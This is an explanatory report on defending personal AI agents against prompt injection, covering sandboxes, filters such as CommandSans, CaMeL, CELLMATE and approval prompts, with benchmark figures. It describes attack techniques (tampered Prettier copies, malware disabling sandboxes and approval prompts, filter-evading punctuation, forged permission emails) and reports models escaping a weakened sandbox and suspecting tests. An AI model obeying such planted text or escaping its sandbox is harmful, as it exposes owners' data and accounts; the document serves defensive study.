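A hijacked agent can misuse any access that its task requires. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that tidies code. A project may contain its own copy of Prettier, which some editors run whenever the programmer saves a file. An agent with permission to edit the project could add malicious code to that copy, and the editor would run it outside the sandbox. The programmer might not see the change, because Git often ignores the folder that holds such copies. The danger is the same as with the planted file in Downloads, except that the programmer wouldn't have to open the malware.

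Running OpenClaw's gateway in a container has a similar limit. Microsoft said in June that the gateway could run under MXC on Windows. A container can stop an attacker who takes over the gateway from reading the owner's tax returns, but the gateway still needs her WhatsApp login, and the attacker could use it to message her contacts.

An allowlist also limits where an agent can send data, but not what data it sends. The Nx attackers published stolen secrets on GitHub, a site that almost any programmer would allow. Withholding the owner's GitHub login from the agent would have made this harder, but an attacker can include his own login in the malware. Malware can send stolen files to any allowed site that accepts uploads, and a forum where the agent can post may be enough to leak a short password.

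### Gaps in coverage

A container protects only against the code inside it. GitHub's new sandbox applies to tools and commands that Copilot starts, but it covers local MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) only "where supported". An agent may have a built-in function that edits files without starting a separate command. If the developer runs only commands in the container, a hostile page could contain instructions to use the built-in function instead. GitHub's description of the Copilot app refers to a sandboxed shell (the program that runs commands), so users shouldn't assume that the sandbox covers every file operation.

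IlSoftware.it suggests a test in which the user creates a project containing nothing private, then asks the agent to open a test file outside the project that the policy should block. Repeating the test with each of the agent's tools would show whether any of them work outside the container.

The sandbox in the Copilot app is off by default, and users turn it on for each project. If the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy, commands in the sandbox fail with an error instead of running without protection. This is safer, but a user who sees the error may turn the sandbox off to finish the job. Companies can require sandboxing and set limits that their developers can't weaken, but home users usually control their own settings.

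Malware already running in the owner's account can avoid the sandbox too. The Nx malware started AI assistants with their approval prompts turned off, and similar malware might start an agent with its sandbox turned off or change the sandbox's settings beforehand.

MXC also doesn't protect against an agent whose developer hasn't adopted it. Clubic points out that protection varies by application and depends on which tasks the developer has isolated. Two agents on the same Windows PC can therefore have very different access, and the owner may have no easy way to tell.

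### Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux

macOS and Linux had their own sandboxes before MXC, and MXC uses them on those systems. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, the part of the macOS kernel that also confines sandboxed apps. A developer writes a profile that forbids everything except the listed exceptions, and macOS applies it before the program starts. Codex uses Seatbelt on Macs as well.

Seatbelt can also limit the permissions that commands inherit on a Mac. Even if Terminal has Full Disk Access, a command it starts can't read the owner's messages when it runs under a Seatbelt profile that blocks access to the messages folder.

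Seatbelt is weaker at controlling network access because it can't filter connections by website name. In the June version of MXC, a Mac policy that listed permitted sites still allowed connections to any site. An owner who wanted a firm limit had to turn the network off.

On Linux, MXC uses bubblewrap by default. This tool lets a program see only some of the files and none of the other running programs, and it doesn't need administrator rights. MXC's June version started with a read-only view of the whole disk and hid only the folders that the policy forbade, so the agent could read the login keys if a developer forgot to forbid their folder. Bubblewrap can cut off the network completely, but MXC's filter for individual sites relied on a proxy that malware can ignore.

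Seatbelt and bubblewrap cost nothing extra and barely slow a program down, so they suit developers building an agent. Writing the rules by hand is too technical for most other people, who benefit when an agent comes with suitable rules already switched on, as Codex does.

### Virtual machines, second computers and the cloud

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs in a full Linux virtual machine on the owner's computer. Holmwood notes that it also has a network allowlist and a filter on the system calls programs can make to the Linux kernel. The owner doesn't have to build the virtual machine or write its rules, so this is one of the few strong forms of isolation that nontechnical people can use. The virtual machine uses more memory and disk space than a process container, and any folder the owner shares with the agent is still at risk.

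Owners can also give the agent its own computer, as some OpenClaw users have done with a Mac mini. Malware on that machine can't read files on the owner's laptop unless the owner has shared them or the malware reaches the laptop over the home network. This separation is easy to understand, but it requires buying another computer and keeping it updated.

Much of the benefit disappears if she signs in to her usual accounts on the second machine. Cloud storage would copy her documents to it, and a file planted there could sync back to her laptop. A separate account for the agent, with copies of only the files it needs, would avoid this. It would be less convenient, since she would have to check the agent's finished work and move it across by hand.

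A cloud agent runs on a computer in the provider's data center. Microsoft sells companies a service called Windows 365 for Agents and describes its cloud computers as disposable if an attacker compromises them. Deleting a compromised computer removes any malware on it, but doesn't retrieve emails the agent has sent or undo changes to accounts it was using. OpenAI's dots offer ordinary subscribers something similar for web tasks. Subscribers have nothing to configure, but they have to trust the provider with their data and access to any accounts they connect.

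For someone who doesn't program, the most practical choices are therefore a cloud agent, a desktop agent with a ready-made virtual machine, or a second computer with its own accounts. A careful user who knows where her private files are can manage GitHub Copilot's folder settings, but writing an MXC policy is a job for the agent's developer.

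## Tests of model training, filters and approval prompts

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do after it follows a hostile instruction. Other defenses try to prevent the harmful action. Developers filter the text an agent reads, restrict what the agent may do with that text, make it ask the owner first, or train models to ignore planted instructions. None of these works every time, and the strictest ones stop the agent from doing some useful work.

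### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it examples. They might ask it to summarise a web page that also contains an instruction to email someone a password. Training then makes the model more likely to write the summary and less likely to obey the page. OpenAI also trains its models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over text from tools. Such training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't rule it out.

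Developers find new examples of attacks by attacking their own models. In December 2025, OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its Atlas browser's agent during internal testing and released a retrained model with stronger safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The company also warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

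AI companies publish test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Attack success rates are hard to compare because some tests count each attempt separately and others give the attacker several tries. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the July system card for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

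In OpenAI's own tests, which count every attempt separately, Sol failed 3.77% of the time. That figure covers indirect attacks, in which the attacker's instruction arrives in an email, web page, file or tool response, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The direct rate matters little for a background agent on a personal computer, because the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker.

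The two companies' tests also rank OpenAI's models differently. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Terra and Luna, the less capable versions, did slightly better than Sol, with rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the other GPT-5.6 versions did worse than Sol. A model's rate therefore depends heavily on the attacks testers choose.

Much of the protection comes from safeguards around the model, such as filters on what it reads. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Some safeguards work much better than others. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

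No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but it would be compatible with attacks succeeding about 2% of the time, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an owner might face.

The attacks in the system card's tests weren't a sample of what a determined attacker would try. Rehberger's August attack, which he designed for Claude Code, usually succeeded against the same model. System cards are more useful for comparing models on the same test than for predicting how often a determined attacker will succeed.

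Newer models seem to resist prompt injection somewhat better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies released further models in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Owners don't automatically benefit, because an agent such as OpenClaw can run on an older or cheaper model.

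Newer models also stay inside a sandbox more often in some tests. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But compared with most recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior outside tests harder to predict.

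Training a model against familiar attacks can make it worse at handling unfamiliar ones. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the sender claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 model still replied to 54.0% of the emails with this claim. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2%.

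SecAlign was also worse at reporting planted instructions. When the researchers asked both models to summarise emails and report anything suspicious, neither followed the planted instructions, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original model. This result comes from one open model, so it may not apply to Claude or GPT.

### Filters that remove instructions

A filter checks text before the model reads it. Some filters block a whole email or page if any of it looks suspicious, so one false alarm can stop the agent's work. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that deletes only the suspicious words.

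CommandSans removes every token it classifies as part of an instruction to an AI, whether or not the instruction is malicious. If an email asks its human reader to pay an invoice and tells her email assistant to forward her bank statements, it would remove only the second request. The filter is a small language model that can't follow instructions, which makes it harder to hijack.

The team tested CommandSans on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. The table shows results for an agent running GPT-4o. The version of CommandSans in the table had extra training on synthetic attacks.

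| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| Filter that blocks whole texts | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0% |
| CommandSans | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |

The blocking filter stopped every attack but made the agent almost useless. CommandSans stopped most attacks and kept the agent useful. The agent also did better with CommandSans on tasks without an attack, but this may be chance because there were only 97 tasks. On the other two models tested, the same version of CommandSans cut the attack success rate to less than 1%, although the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

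CommandSans did much worse with code. On another benchmark, attacks hidden in material for programming questions succeeded 35.5% of the time without the filter and 33.0% with it. The filter removed the instructions but left the malicious code beside them. This is a serious weakness for an agent that installs software, because the code can do harm without instructing the model.

Das and colleagues also invited experts to defeat the filter. The attackers could read its source code, see which parts of each email it had deleted, and revise their attacks accordingly. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without the filter. Most of the successful attacks put punctuation inside important words so that the filter no longer recognised them. One attacker instead presented his instructions as "third-party compliance rules". Retraining the filter reduced the success rate to 1.7%, but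 the attackers hadn't had a chance to adapt to the new version.

Other defenses that rely on a model have fared badly against attackers who studied them. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) says that adaptive attackers "appear to always break" them. The paper promotes a different kind of defense, but its claim fits how these filters work, since an attacker can keep rewriting a message until the filter fails to recognise it.

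A filter may miss a convincing lie because nothing in the text shows that it is false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters on their pairs of emails. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out the emails with a false claim of permission, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was difficult because a filter that receives only the email can't check what the owner has allowed.

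Some instructions to an AI are legitimate. A skill, for example, consists largely of such instructions, so CommandSans would remove most of what makes it useful. A developer could exempt skills from filtering, but then malicious skills would get through.

### Repeated exposure

A background agent may read hundreds of emails and web pages a week, so a low success rate can still lead to an infection eventually. If each hostile item has a probability p of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n items is:

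1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile item has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 18% after 100 items and 50% after about 350. Most owners' agents probably don't meet many hostile items, but an attacker can send a hundred emails almost for free.

Outcomes aren't usually independent. The next table compares the formula's predictions with results for several Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from Schneier.

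| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after more attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, probably because the average hides large differences between situations. Some can be easy to attack, while in others every attempt fails. For example, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical desktop they succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

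The true risk can also be higher than the formula predicts. For example, if an attacker has 100 messages and each works in a separate 1% of situations, one of them will always work. The success rate may also rise over time, because attackers learn from failures and because text planted in an agent's memory can make later attacks more effective.

A criminal who attacks many people can expect the same number of successes whether or not the outcomes are independent. If an attack works 0.2% of the time and reaches 100,000 agents, the expected number of successes is 200.

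### Restricting actions by design

CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted text, so the design doesn't depend on a model to recognise an attack.

Suppose an owner asks her agent to find her plumber's latest email and send him a photo of the boiler. One model sees only her request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the plumber's address and sends the photo there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and can only return the address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block the photo if the address came from a source that the owner's rules treat as untrusted.

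A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step such as downloading a program, because the planning model has already written the plan. It could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. The rules about data have to block that address, but rules that are too strict will also stop the owner from writing to a new plumber.

CaMeL works badly when an agent has to read something before it can choose its next step, such as an error message when repairing software. Das and colleagues report that CaMeL securely completes 67% to 77% of tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report 84% for an agent without the defense, so the loss on that benchmark is moderate.

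CaMeL is also harder to apply to agents that click on a screen, because a click can do almost anything, while a tool called "send email" has a clear meaning. Meng and colleagues report that a version of CaMeL for such agents remains open to attacks that alter the page so that a permitted click has a different effect.

In December 2025, Google published a less restrictive design for agents in its Chrome browser. Chrome limits an agent to websites related to its task and sets whether it can act on each site or only read it. Another model, which doesn't see the web pages, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user before steps such as a purchase. An instruction on a shop's page therefore couldn't simply make an agent comparing washing machines open the user's bank website.

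The site limits can interfere with a task that unexpectedly leads to a new site. Meng and colleagues also consider Chrome's permissions too coarse. An agent allowed to act on a mail site to send a reply may also be able to delete messages there, unless another check stops it.

Their own system, CELLMATE, controls individual actions on a site. It checks the requests the browser sends to the website instead of the clicks that cause them. A click on the same spot can mean different things on different pages, but placing an order on Amazon always sends a recognisable request. The website's developers publish a list of what each request does. Before the agent starts, a model uses the owner's instructions to choose the permissions the agent needs, and the owner confirms them. CELLMATE can, for example, let an agent place an order only if the total is below $50. It also has to count the orders,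 because a hijacked agent could otherwise get around the limit by placing two $49 orders.

The researchers tested CELLMATE on the code-sharing site GitLab. They assumed that an attacker had already taken full control of the agent, and wrote 12 attack scripts with goals such as stealing access tokens and deleting projects. The agent's permitted task was to comment on a problem report or vote for it. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. In a separate speed test, it slowed browsing by 7.25% to 15%.

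All 12 attacks needed an action that the task didn't. CELLMATE wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from posting a harmful comment, because comments were allowed. It rejects vague requests, such as one to buy a coffee maker without naming a shop, and needs an accurate list from each website. It covers only what the agent does on websites, so an agent that can open local files or run commands also needs a sandbox such as MXC.

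### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the owner use knowledge that the agent lacks. For example, she may know that she never asked for a "repair tool". But the prompt helps only if she reads it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. A more useful measure would be how often people approve harmful requests.

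Still, frequent prompts give people good reason to stop reading them. An owner who approves 50 harmless requests a day will have approved 1,500 after a month, and nothing in that experience prepares her to treat a harmful one differently.

Approval prompts are harder to judge when the agent runs in the background. Unless the owner has approved actions in advance, she comes back to a queue of requests and has to decide on each one without having seen the page or email that led to it. A hijacked model may also describe its request misleadingly, so software outside the model should generate the prompt and show the actual command or recipient.

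Asking for permission before the agent starts may work better. CELLMATE does this by showing the owner the permissions for the whole task. At that point she is still at the computer, and the agent hasn't yet read anything an attacker could have written. However, she has to predict what the task will require, and any unnecessary permission she grants lasts until the task ends.

Clear limits in the owner's instructions can also help. In one experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email from a colleague that combined an authorised request, such as updating a tracker, with an unauthorised request to message someone outside the company. Without an explicit limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the instructions required the owner's approval for outside messages, GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% and the other two never did.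 But nobody in this test was trying to deceive the agents, and an attacker can still fool a model that enforces a written limit into believing the owner has given approval.

### Why some injections may always work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of training or filtering can prevent every attack without also blocking legitimate work. Their argument has four premises:

1. **Whether an action is right can depend on facts outside the text.** An email may claim that a department head has approved a refund. Paying it is right if the claim is true and wrong if it is false, even though the words are the same.
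2. **An agent can't check every such fact.** It may have no access to the department head or the relevant records.
3. **An attacker can sometimes imitate an honest case perfectly.** The agent then sees exactly the same thing in both cases, including the results of any checks it can make.
4. **An agent can base its decision only on what it sees.** If it pays the refund with probability p in the honest case, it must also pay with probability p in the fraudulent one.

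The agent therefore falls for the fraud with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays only 10% of the time refuses 90% of the honest requests. The result applies only to cases that the agent can't tell apart, so it doesn't mean that half of all attacks succeed.

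The proof is simple and sound, but it doesn't show that attackers can create such cases against every agent, and the practical risk depends on how often they can. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which one AI model wrote deceptive emails to an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The attacking model could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three series.

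Emails tailored to the assistant eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for untailored emails. The most common trick was to include a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. However, the researchers had told the assistant to act without asking the user, which removed an obvious way to catch the forgery.

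The best reply is to accept the proof but note that an agent doesn't have to treat every action alike. A developer can set p to zero for dangerous actions unless the agent can verify the permission. A mail program could check the owner's sent folder to see whether she wrote the message, and an agent could refuse to run any program that only a web page has recommended. The agent would reject some honest recommendations too, but most owners would probably accept that to avoid malware.

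Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that reliable verification removes the problem in the cases it covers, but argue that each check covers only some situations and attackers can keep inventing new ones. This limit matters more for an agent that answers strangers' emails all night, which has to act on many claims it can't check, than for one that sorts holiday photos without internet access, which has to act on almost none.
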